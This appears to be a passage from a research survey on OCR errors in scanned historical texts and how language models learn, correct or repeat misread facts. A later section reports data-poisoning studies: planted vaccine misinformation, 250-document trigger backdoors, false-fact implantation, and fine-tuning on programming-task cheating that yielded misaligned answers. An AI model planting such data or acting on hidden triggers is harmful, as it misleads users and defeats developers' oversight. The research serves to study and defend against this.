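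Random strings of letters had much less effect, lowering the large model's score by only 1.9 points. A random string doesn't resemble a familiar word, so the model has no likely word to substitute. This suggests that names like Marton, which closely resemble a more common name, are most at risk. VLMs designed for OCR were less affected, with GLM-OCR losing only 1.6 points on the similar-looking letters.

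### Modern facts in old books

A model's predictions reflect the text it was trained on, most of which is recent. That would explain Levine and colleagues' finding that newer OCR systems had inserted modern facts into old texts.

An invented modern fact is worse than a garbled word for a model such as talkie, which should have no information from after 1930. One false sentence in the transcript of a 1910 newspaper could expose it to a later event, and a filter that relies on the newspaper's date would let the sentence through. In an ordinary model's training data, the modern fact may well be true, but it still falsifies the record of what people knew or believed in 1910.

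A model that has recognized a book as old may also err in the opposite direction, making the text look older than it is. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* proposes two measures for eighteenth-century Russian books. One tracks how many old letters a model preserves, and the other tracks how often it inserts archaic letters that aren't on the page.

### Correcting old transcripts without the page

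Rescanning and retranscribing a large collection takes work, so some projects use a language model to correct the existing OCR text. The model usually doesn't have the page image. It has only the damaged text and the language patterns it learned in training, which are enough to correct "tbe" to "the" but not to determine that 1887 should be 1837.

In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on eighteenth-century English books and Finnish newspapers from 1836 to 1918. The table shows how much each of four models reduced the character error rate (CER). A negative number means the "corrected" text was worse than the uncorrected OCR text.

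| Model | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.7% | −47.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 35.6% | −19.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −14.9% | −76.5% |

The English pages had an average character error rate of about 7%, so a reduction of 58.1% would leave roughly 2.9%. All six open models made the Finnish text worse. None of them officially supported Finnish, and a model that predicts Finnish poorly has little basis for correcting it.

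The results depend heavily on whether modernized spelling counts as an error. Kanerva and colleagues did not penalize certain modernized letters, such as s for the long s in English and v for w in Finnish. If they had, GPT-4o's English gain would have fallen to 34.9%, and its Finnish result would have changed from an 11.9% improvement to a 10.1% loss.

The Llama models also often added text of their own, such as "Here is the corrected text" before the answer and a list of changes after it. Before the researchers removed these additions, all three Llama models scored worse than no correction. A project that skipped this step would leave the model's comments in the text of an eighteenth-century book.

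The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, especially in Finnish. But a new transcription from the image can also fix misread dates. In Semnani and colleagues' experiment, extra training on historical pages raised a small VLM's score on printed Finnish by 32.9 points. The two studies used different pages and measures, but they suggest that transcribing the image again is better where the scans are good enough.

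### The case for transcribing again

FineBooks found that leading open models cost between a few cents and a few dollars per thousand pages. At one dollar per thousand, transcribing the roughly 335 million pages in Harvard's collection would cost about $335,000, a small amount compared with the cost of training a large model. The talkie experiments showed that cleaner text also makes training more efficient. Majstorovic and van Strien consider current models generally suitable for improving training collections such as the Common Pile.

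The main worry is that re-transcription replaces errors people can see with errors they can't. But a larger share of plausible errors doesn't necessarily mean a larger number:

plausible errors per 100 words = errors per 100 words × share that are plausible

If half of TrOCR's wrong words are real words, its 3.89 errors per 100 words include about 1.95 plausible ones. Qwen makes 2.48 errors per 100 words, so more than 78% of them would have to be plausible for it to produce more plausible errors than TrOCR. Vesalainen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two models' proportions, so Qwen probably made fewer errors of both kinds.

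The advantage should be larger against truly old OCR. On the median Uruguayan page, Tesseract got 29.6% of words wrong and Qwen 3.6 got 5.0% wrong. Even if only a fifth of Tesseract's errors were plausible, they would outnumber all of Qwen's errors.

That calculation favors re-transcription, but it counts every plausible error equally. An invented name in a list of prisoners matters more than "a" for "the", and no one has measured how often each system makes serious errors. Garbled text is also useful as a warning, since someone who sees "tbe" and "whicli" all over a page will hesitate to trust a date on it. A page that reads perfectly apart from one false name gives neither a reader nor a text-quality filter any such reason for doubt.

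Active History notes that OCR systems developed to supply training text often produce output of little use in the humanities. A collection could be much better for training a model and still be unsuitable for quotation.

Some precautions would reduce the risk with little extra work. A separate program can identify blank pages from the image before the VLM processes them, as Reflection AI's filter does, just as a speech detector can remove silence before Whisper transcribes a recording. Projects can also keep the old transcript and compare it with the new one. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining several systems because traditional OCR and VLMs may fail in different places. An older program is probably the better check on a VLM, since two VLMs might both return the more common "Martin", while a program that follows the letter shapes might return "Marton" or something garbled.

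FineBooks plans to re-transcribe about 200,000 public-domain items from the Biodiversity Heritage Library and publish the results. These items already have OCR text, so software could list every name and year on which the two versions disagree, and people could check a sample against the page images. That would provide the missing figure for how many facts a new transcription corrects for each one it corrupts.

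## Scattered errors against consistent ones: a controlled experiment

A training set often contains several versions of the same fact, some correct and some misread. A language model is more likely to repeat the correct version if the misreadings differ from one another. The model then divides probability among several wrong versions, so the correct one is usually still the most likely. If every bad copy has the same error, the correct version loses this advantage. The best controlled evidence comes from small models trained on contradictory algebra, so applying it to OCR requires some inference.

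### Matching the frequencies

Suppose a sentence in the training text has several possible endings, and ending i occurs with frequency fᵢ. If the model gives that ending a probability of pᵢ, its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is:

loss = −Σ fᵢ log pᵢ

The loss is lowest when every pᵢ equals fᵢ, so the model does best by matching the frequencies in its training text.

Suppose ten documents give a person's birth year. Five have the correct year, 1837, and the other five have five different misreadings: 1887, 1831, 1857, 1637 and 1337. The prediction with the lowest loss gives a probability of 0.5 to 1837 and 0.1 to each wrong year, for a loss of about 1.50 (using natural logarithms). A model that gave 0.9 to the correct year and 0.02 to each of the others would have a loss of about 2.01, so training would push it back toward the frequencies in the documents.

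In this example 1837 is five times as likely as any other year, although the training did not favor it for being true. If all five bad documents said 1887, then 1837 and 1887 would each have a probability of 0.5.

What a user sees also depends on how the software picks an answer from these probabilities. Most chatbots have a setting called temperature (τ), which changes each probability before the choice:

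new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model would answer 1837 half the time. At 0.5, it would do so 83% of the time, and at 0 it always gives the most likely answer. *Transcendence* (2024) compares a low temperature to a majority vote among the sources in the training data. The vote doesn't help if the errors are identical. With five copies of 1837 and five of 1887, the two years tie at any temperature. With four copies of 1837 and six of 1887, a model at temperature 0 would give the wrong year every time.

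Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used invented facts to test whether a model that learns from many writers can avoid their individual errors. They simulated 100 writers, each of whom had 20% of the facts right and made errors independently of the others, and trained GPT-2 on their writing. When the model always gave its most likely answer, it was right more than 80% of the time. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' own. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, which would make those errors harder to avoid.

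Real models only approximate frequency matching. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found in several languages that models recall common facts much better than rare ones, so a model may not have learned either version of an obscure birth date.

### The same problem, solved correctly and wrongly

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) asked whether models do more than match the frequencies in their training data. Each training set contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

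In one version of the training set, the errors were random. For example, a wrong solution to "simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x" might contain a slip in the last step and give 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets. That rule turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives a final answer of 2x + 5.

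Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this makes models look better than they are. In the birth-year example, 1837 beats 1887 by 0.5 to 0.1, which looks like a preference for the truth but is only frequency matching. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that the error-making program could have produced, 12 per problem on average, and added up their probabilities:

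share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. The table shows this share for four model sizes. It also shows the usual pairwise result, the percentage of problems on which the correct answer beat the one error in the training text.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Pairwise result, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
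|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, only the largest model gave correct answers more often than their proportional share, by 9 points. With the pairwise method, this advantage would have appeared to be 37 points, and the effect would have looked large at every model size.

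The smaller models' figures are low because small models are bad at algebra, not because they favored errors. When Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on similar problems with no errors, it put about a third of the probability on wrong answers that it had never encountered. On another set of problems, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the advantage appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

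Correct answers had no advantage at any model size when the wrong answers followed one false rule. Their share was slightly below 50% because the wrong answers were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. The largest model's share was 49.3% on problems whose right and wrong answers had the same length.

Random errors did less damage than consistent ones even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, frequency matching would give the correct answer 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. When 60% of the solutions instead followed a single false rule, the smallest model favored the false answer in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, it did so in 90%.

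Krestnikov distinguishes a real preference for correct answers from the effect of different errors splitting the probability among themselves. The distinction matters for understanding how models learn, but either way, users get more correct answers when the training errors are random. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most likely answers, the one trained on random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained on a false rule got 35.5%.

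### Errors that a model can predict

OCR errors often vary without being random, and the surrounding text may reveal which one to expect. Krestnikov tested something similar in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The wrong answer to a multiplication was off by one of ten fixed amounts, depending on the last digit of a number in the problem. In a harder version, the amount depended on the last digits of two or three numbers.

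| Errors in the training text | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| Random | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| Predictable from two or three digits (two smallest models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| Predictable from one digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct answer fell from about 5 points above an even split to about 7 points below it when the model could learn which error to expect.

This doesn't show that the models came to favor the errors. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the error that fit the pattern, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability in a model with 474 million parameters. Its overall share was low because the model also gave some probability to other wrong answers. The model may just have had lower confidence in the right answer. Krestnikov could not check this, having deleted the models' weights.

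### The compression explanation that failed

The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has since withdrawn. The explanation starts from the fact that predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. A single correct method or a single false rule takes little space to store, but thousands of unrelated errors take a lot. A model that learns the shortest description of its training text should therefore favor the correct method over random errors, and more strongly as the errors become harder to describe.

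Krestnikov built two experiments to test this idea, and both at first seemed to support it. In one, the wrong solutions followed several false rules instead of one. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise result from 47.0% to 79.1%. But the correct answer's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the two false rules had only split the remaining probability between them.

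The other experiment used a single false rule with 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share against the one error in the training text rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the number of constants increased. Its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Compression may still play a part, but these experiments provide no evidence that it does.

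A model's weak preference for correct answers usually fails against consistent errors, but the same experiment produced an exception. The rule with one constant was perfectly consistent, yet models still gave the correct answer 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but it may have mattered that the rule spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct.

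### France becomes Japan

Krestnikov also tried the comparison on ordinary prose. The training text came from 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with false names. In one version, a program replaced each name with a random name of the same type. In the other, it made the same replacement everywhere, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Krestnikov then gave the models 2,000 pairs of new paragraphs, one true and one altered, and checked which paragraph in each pair the models assigned the higher probability.

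With consistent replacement, the models favored the true paragraph 45.9% to 48.7% of the time, which is slightly below chance and agrees with the algebra.

With random replacement, the models favored the true paragraph about 70% of the time. This figure is hard to use because a typical paragraph had eight altered names, each of which could have been replaced with any of a great many others, so a model that only matched frequencies would favor the true paragraph in nearly every comparison. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible errors didn't work either. Even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible replacements, and a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia put only 5.6% of the probability on the correct text.

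The Wikipedia test therefore supports only half of the result, that consistent errors go uncorrected. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones and had no other source of knowledge. A commercial model is trained on millions of other documents that mention France, which would greatly outnumber a few thousand paragraphs about Japan.

Other text can expose an error even without stating the right answer. When Krestnikov added tasks that depended on the result of an incorrectly solved problem, the models favored the correct solution more often, though this was measured only with the pairwise method. Similarly, the age on a gravestone might contradict a misread year of death, but usually nothing contradicts a misread birth year in a short notice.

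### Smudges, the long s and false eagles

Krestnikov's experiments used no scanned text, so applying them to OCR is an inference. The useful question is how far the misreadings of a particular word or number agree. Let c be the share of copies that are correct, and q the share of the wrong copies that have the most common misreading. The correct version is the most frequent one if:

c > q / (1 + q)

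If the bad copies are split equally among five different errors, q is 0.2 and the correct version needs just over a sixth of the copies. If half of the bad copies share the same error, it needs just over a third, and if they all do, it needs more than half.

Dirt on the page mostly produces scattered errors. *GBS* (2010), a blog post about Google's scanned books, mentions mildew, damp stains, handwritten notes and bits of paper, all of which OCR software may try to read as letters. A stain that covers a year in one library's copy is unlikely to cover it in another's. The errors won't be completely random, though, because a damaged 3 looks more like an 8 than a 1, so two smudged copies of 1837 could both become 1887.

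The old long s produces consistent errors because it looks like an f in every copy. In *Finding the long s*, Berson (2011) forwarded a message from Brian Ogilvie, who was surprised that "papist" seemed so rare before 1800 in Google's charts of word use. Google's software had read it "fairly reliably" as "papift". In *Where were "should", "shall", and "must" in the 18th Century?* (2014), someone noticed the same gap for these very common verbs and wondered if people had stopped using them. The reply quoted Google, which acknowledged that its 2009 text often had "beft" for "best" and said its OCR had improved since.

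Most of these errors are garbled, so a filter can find them. However, the long s also turned many innocent uses of "suck" into an obscenity. The errors are also predictable, like those in Krestnikov's larger models. A model can learn that "beft" belongs in eighteenth-century text, which may keep it from using the word in answers to modern questions. A misread year gives no such clue to its origin.

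Copying can make any error consistent. If one library scans a rare book badly and ten websites post the text, all ten have the same wrong year. Removing duplicates from the training text helps a great deal here, since exact copies are the easiest to find. It usually leaves separate scans of the book in place because their scattered errors make the texts differ, as with the court decisions in the Common Pile. It also won't remove articles and family trees whose writers took the wrong year from the bad scan.

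The National Library of Sweden found a common, consistent error while preparing newspapers to train a Swedish version of BERT. *Playing with Words at the National Library of Sweden* (Malmsten, Börjeson and Haffenden, 2020) reports that the OCR software often read "om" ("about") as "orn". That isn't a Swedish word, so a correction step apparently changed it to "örn" ("eagle"). The word "om" appears on about 82% of newspaper pages, and more than half of its occurrences were wrong.

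In this case the misreading was more common than the correct word. Newspapers made up about 86% of the training text, and a model that matched its word frequencies would have predicted "örn" (eagle) in most of the places where a newspaper had printed "om" (about). The team replaced every "örn" with "om" before training, including those that were correct. In total they corrected 13 million words. They noticed the problem because "om" is so common. A surname that the software misread just as consistently would have been much harder to spot.

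### When every library uses the same software

A smudge causes scattered errors only if the software transcribes the smudged text differently from copy to copy. A vision-language model that writes "Martin" for an illegible "Marton" may do so in every copy.

*Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* found this kind of pattern in transcriptions of eighteenth-century Russian books. The models kept inserting old letters that Peter the Great's reforms had abolished. The errors differed between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a library that used several companies' models would get more varied errors than one that used a single model.

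Software can also use such differences to find badly transcribed pages. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) describes a method that has several vision-language models transcribe a page and treats disagreement as a sign of error. On 1,000 pages from real documents, the method scored 48.0 to 51.3 out of 100 at judging transcript quality, compared with 36.1 to 40.0 for asking a model to compare the transcript with the image. It was still far from reliable, and it can't detect an error that all the models make.

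Shared errors are common in at least one other task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models should agree on errors less often in transcription, which has far more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice test, but their agreement still shouldn't be taken as proof that a reading is correct.

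### Formal and well-spelled text

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that the style of a text also affects which version of a fact a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. One version might read like a newspaper report and the other like a novel. Each version appeared in five different wordings, so neither appeared more often than the other.

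The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on these biographies and checked which version of each fact it assigned a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Favored style, compared with | All five facts | Birth dates only |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, with novel | 63.9% | 80.1% |
| Newspaper, with social media | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| Scientific report, with novel | 61.8% | 75.5% |
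| Scientific report, with social media | 59.1% | 76.0% |
| Good spelling, with poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% |

The effect was strongest for birth dates, which are also among the facts that OCR most easily corrupts, but this may depend on how the test sentences are worded. When they sounded like a novel, the newspaper's advantage over the novel on birth dates shrank to 57.0%, though its average across all five facts hardly changed. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, and Chinese models showed similar preferences in Chinese.

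The poorly spelled biographies contained phrases such as "hiyer edukashun", which look like a careless writer's mistakes rather than a scanner's. A page full of OCR errors such as "tbe" and "whicli" might have the same effect, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

They think models learn these preferences from agreement between texts. Newspapers tend to agree with other sources more than novels do, so during pretraining a model could learn to rely on a newspaper's style. To test this, they attributed the biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and added more biographies that mostly agreed with one group. The model then favored that group on people with no other evidence. In another test, the extra biographies agreed with the novels nine times as often as with the newspapers, and the usual preference for newspaper style reversed. When they agreed with both equally often, the preference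 disappeared.

These experiments suggest that models give extra weight to the kinds of text that are usually right. This is sensible in general, but it makes models more likely to retain the occasional error in such text. The experiments don't prove that the preferences arose the same way in pretraining, because they used a finished model fine-tuned on invented people.

### What later studies found about style

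Later results are mixed. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on thousands of made-up documents that all supported one false claim, such as a baking temperature of 450°F for cakes. They rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none, but this made no difference to how well the training implanted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened the effect on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic. Clear statements of the claim and agreement between the documents mattered much more.

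This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues. Their training set contained two conflicting accounts, and style could affect which one the model learned. Slocum and colleagues' new documents all agreed, so there was less for style to affect. They also found that a model learned a claim more easily if the claim was already plausible to it. A birth year that is off by fifty years is about as plausible as the real one.

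Other studies have tested how models handle conflicting documents in a prompt, as in a retrieval system. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. Most models favored government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

Repetition overturned this order. When two social media users gave the same answer in separate tables, every model favored them over the government. Showing one user's table twice moved the result by 30 points, nearly as much as the 34 points for two different users. Naming both users above a single table moved it by only 6. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of independent sources. This suggests that in a retrieval system, two copies of the same bad scan could carry almost as much weight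 as two separate books.

Schuster and colleagues used extra training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% in a small model, but they tested it only on the same kind of artificial conflict. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model it tested consistently relied on the more trustworthy of two conflicting sources. GPT-4o often favored whichever source came last.

### A wrong year in a learned journal

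These findings suggest two reasons why language models may be more likely to learn a plausible error if it appears in a scholarly journal. Websites and databases often get a journal's text from a single scan, so every copy has the same error. The article is also formal and well spelled, and a misread year doesn't change that. "Vegetative electron microscopy" fits this description, although nobody has tested whether style helped models learn it.

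Neither advantage guarantees that a model will repeat the error. Equally formal books may give the correct year, which would cancel the advantage of style, and enough correct copies will outweigh the scan. But an obscure person's birth year may appear in only a few places, or just one. The next section covers how few copies of a falsehood are enough for a model to repeat it.

Later training is unlikely to remove such an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that pretrained models can repeat factual errors from their training text, and that later training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers know about those falsehoods, but probably not about a misread year in an old journal.

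Correcting the garbled words on a page without looking at the image could even make matters worse, because a model may then give more weight to the misread year that remains. To test this, someone could train one copy of a model on conflicting biographies with real OCR damage and another copy on the same biographies after such cleaning, then compare how often each gives the wrong year.

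## How few copies of a falsehood are enough: misinformation planted in medical training data

Nobody seems to have measured how many bad scans it takes for a language model to repeat a misreading. The nearest figures come from security studies of data poisoning, in which researchers put a known amount of false or harmful text into a training set and then test the model. In these experiments, a few hundred to a few thousand documents that agreed with each other were enough. A misread birth year may appear in only one document, and a single document often leaves no lasting trace in the model.

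### One token in 100,000

Alber, Yang and colleagues published the best-known experiment on planting medical misinformation in training data in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They used the Pile, a large public training set that includes medical papers. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The false text came to 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each.

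The team trained its own models on the altered text. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, names GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets, but only OpenAI and Meta could have changed those models' pretraining data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, note that Alber and colleagues compared their models with unpoisoned ones and had clinicians judge the output for harm. The clinicians didn't know which model had written each passage.

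The 4.8% could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If an ordinary model wrote something harmful in 20% of passages, the first would raise that to about 21% and the second to 24.8%. Either is a large effect for one token in 100,000.

The fraction looks less surprising when the planted articles are compared only with other text about vaccines. Most of the Pile is about other subjects, so it doesn't contradict false claims about vaccines. If 9 million of the other tokens were about vaccines, the planted articles would make up 10% of the text on the subject, and a model that matched the frequencies in its training text would learn some of their claims.

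### Why the benchmarks missed it

According to NYU Langone, the most popular open benchmarks for medical models couldn't detect the poisoned ones. These benchmarks cover all of medicine, so presumably few of their questions were about the altered subjects.

Tian and Rizoiu found something similar when they trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones. On MMLU, a general test of 14,042 questions, the copy trained on falsehoods scored only 0.31 points lower than the other, a difference that could easily be chance. It scored 4.39 points below the original model, but the copy trained on true statements had lost almost as much, so nearly all of that loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, likewise report that plausible misinformation can overwrite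 particular facts without lowering a model's overall performance, although it did harm some commonsense reasoning.

Alber and colleagues also built a checker that compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of harmful passages. This measure, called sensitivity, doesn't count false alarms, so a checker that flagged every passage would score 100%.

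The approach suits medicine, where experts have already recorded many of the important relationships in databases. It would help little with the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century clergyman, which probably isn't in any such database. If it is, someone may have copied it from the same bad scan.

### 250 documents that taught gibberish

The result from the Pile doesn't show whether the share of false text or the number of false documents matters. For a larger model such as Beam, whose training corpus has 23.8 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 238 million tokens, or about 476,000 articles of the same length. If the number of documents matters, 2,000 might still be enough.

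In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

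These documents taught the model to write gibberish whenever the prompt contained a particular string of characters, called a trigger. Without the trigger, the model wrote normally. The documents did not teach a false fact, so news that "250 documents can poison a model of any size" is easy to misread as a claim about misinformation.

A trigger is also much easier to teach than a false claim about a well-known subject. It appears only in the planted documents, so gibberish follows it every time, however much clean text there is. A false claim about vaccines appears alongside many true ones, and a bigger training set usually contains more of those. This is an inference from how models match the frequencies in their training text, and Souly and colleagues didn't test it. If it is right, a misread fact about an obscure person is more like the trigger, because no other text contradicts it.

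The number 250 isn't a fixed threshold either. Souly and colleagues also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. The speed depended on how they had mixed the planted text into the training data, but they couldn't determine why from three comparisons.

Adding clean text can also strengthen the effect of bad data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with the same distinctive instruction in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers, meaning ones its developer wouldn't want, about 7% of the time, no more than before. When clean examples without the instruction made up 80% of the mixture, the rate rose to 16% for prompts that contained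 the instruction. The contrast apparently taught the model to associate the bad behavior with the instruction. A misread year has no such marker, so this effect is unlikely to matter for isolated wrong digits.

### How many documents teach a false fact

Slocum and colleagues provide a better estimate for false facts. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 made-up documents for each false claim. The model's answers typically began to follow the claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Claims that contradicted basic science needed more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well, which suggests that copies of one text can have much of the same effect as separate texts.

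Tian and Rizoiu planted false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" in the data used to further train eight models. With 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

| Study | What the planted text taught | Amount | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | Vaccine misinformation | 2,000 articles | 0.001% |
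| Souly and colleagues, largest model | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 0.00016% |
| Slocum and colleagues | One false claim | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | about half |
| Tian and Rizoiu, two smallest models | False capitals for 11 countries | 1,000 sentences per country | about 35% |

The shares differ by a factor of more than 300,000, but the amounts differ by a factor of only 40. This fits the idea that the number of documents matters more than their share. However, the studies measured very different things, and the last two gave already trained models further training on concentrated misinformation.

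In Tian and Rizoiu's data, the effect of false statements also depends heavily on the number of correct ones. For their two smallest models, the training text kept 465 true statements about each country's capital. With 500 false statements, slightly more than half of the total, each model preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases, and with 1,000 it did so in all 33. The models therefore began to prefer the false capital around the point where false statements outnumbered true ones, as frequency matching predicts, although they had also learned the real capitals in their original training.

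Models that preferred a false answer to a direct question didn't always use it in other tasks. In a guessing game, the models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then used their answers to pick one of eight cities. With 1,000 false statements per country, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the truth. The rule also made more wrong picks overall with the poisoned models, including some cities that were neither the true capital nor the planted one.

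### Repetition and memory

Older research had already found that models remember what they encounter often. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes checking whether models could reproduce passages that appeared between 2 and 900 times in their training text. The share they reproduced followed a roughly log-linear trend:

share reproduced ≈ a + b × log(number of copies)

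On this pattern, going from 2 copies of a passage to 20 raises the chance that a model reproduces it about as much as going from 20 to 200. In rare cases, models reproduced passages that had only a few copies. That may be how GPT-3 came to complete the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which originated in two old articles, though nobody has counted the copies of those articles in its training data.

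Reproducing a passage is easier than answering a question about it, since the prompt supplies the opening words. For each question it tested, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned the people, places or things in both the question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when more such documents existed, and this was true even of a model with 176 billion parameters. The researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

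Models have improved a great deal since 2022, and *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews later work showing that larger models can memorize a passage after fewer repetitions. A number of copies too small to affect a 2022 model may therefore be enough to affect a current one.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes knowledge in training data as following a steep power law, with a few facts appearing constantly and most appearing rarely. Scanned books and local newspapers probably contain an unusually large share of the rare facts.

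### Facts that appear once

If a fact appears only once in the training text and the scan is wrong, there is no correct copy to offset the error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that even with error-free training text, a calibrated model must make up certain kinds of facts at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once.

Calibration here refers to the probabilities a model assigns to the statements it generates, not its stated confidence. The proof also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, so nobody could work them out from other text.

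The argument begins with an estimate that statisticians call Good–Turing. If a text contains n statements of some kind, and N₁ of them give a fact found nowhere else in it, the chance that the next statement from the same source gives a new fact is about N₁/n. A model that imitates the source well will also produce statements that weren't in its training text about that often. Since the facts are arbitrary, the model has to invent the details, and nearly all inventions are wrong. The result is a lower limit:

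error rate ≥ N₁/n − miscalibration − small corrections

Suppose a training set has 10,000 sentences giving someone's birth year. Of these, 2,000 are about people whose birth year appears only once, and the other 8,000 are about 500 famous people. Then N₁/n is 2,000/10,000, or 20%. Ignoring the small corrections, a perfectly calibrated model would make up at least 20% of the birth years it wrote. If the model were miscalibrated by 5 percentage points, that minimum would fall to 15%.

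A model could avoid these errors by writing only about the 500 famous people, but it would then be badly calibrated, because real text keeps mentioning new people. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately shifting a model's probabilities toward facts it had learned well worsened its calibration but reduced its false statements. This would not help with a misreading that the model had learned well.

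Facts seen once serve only to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, so the 20% doesn't mean that the model will be wrong about 20% of people, or about everyone it encountered once. The theory also gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once, such as references to published books and articles. Invented citations, like those in *Mata v. Avianca*, therefore need a different explanation if the real cases appear often in the training text. Later training can reduce made-up facts, though grading that rewards guessing works against this, as a later section explains.

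The theorem assumes clean text, so OCR errors are in addition to its limit. If 7.8% of years are misread, as in the earlier example, about 156 of the 2,000 people mentioned once would appear only with a wrong birth year. The famous people would have about 624 misread years between them, but each has 16 sentences on average, so the correct year would usually outnumber the misread ones.

Scattered misreadings also distort the estimate. If one of a famous person's 16 sentences gives the year as 1887 instead of 1837, a program would count the false year as another fact that appears once. If all 624 misreadings were different, N₁ would rise from 2,000 to 2,624 and the estimated limit from 20% to about 26%, even though the source had no more unseen facts.

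### Why one sighting often leaves no memory

The 156 wrong birth years would become 156 false answers only if the model memorized all of them, which is unlikely. Each training step changes the model slightly, and later steps on unrelated text change many of the same parameters again. Most of the effect of a single sentence disappears unless another copy reinforces it.

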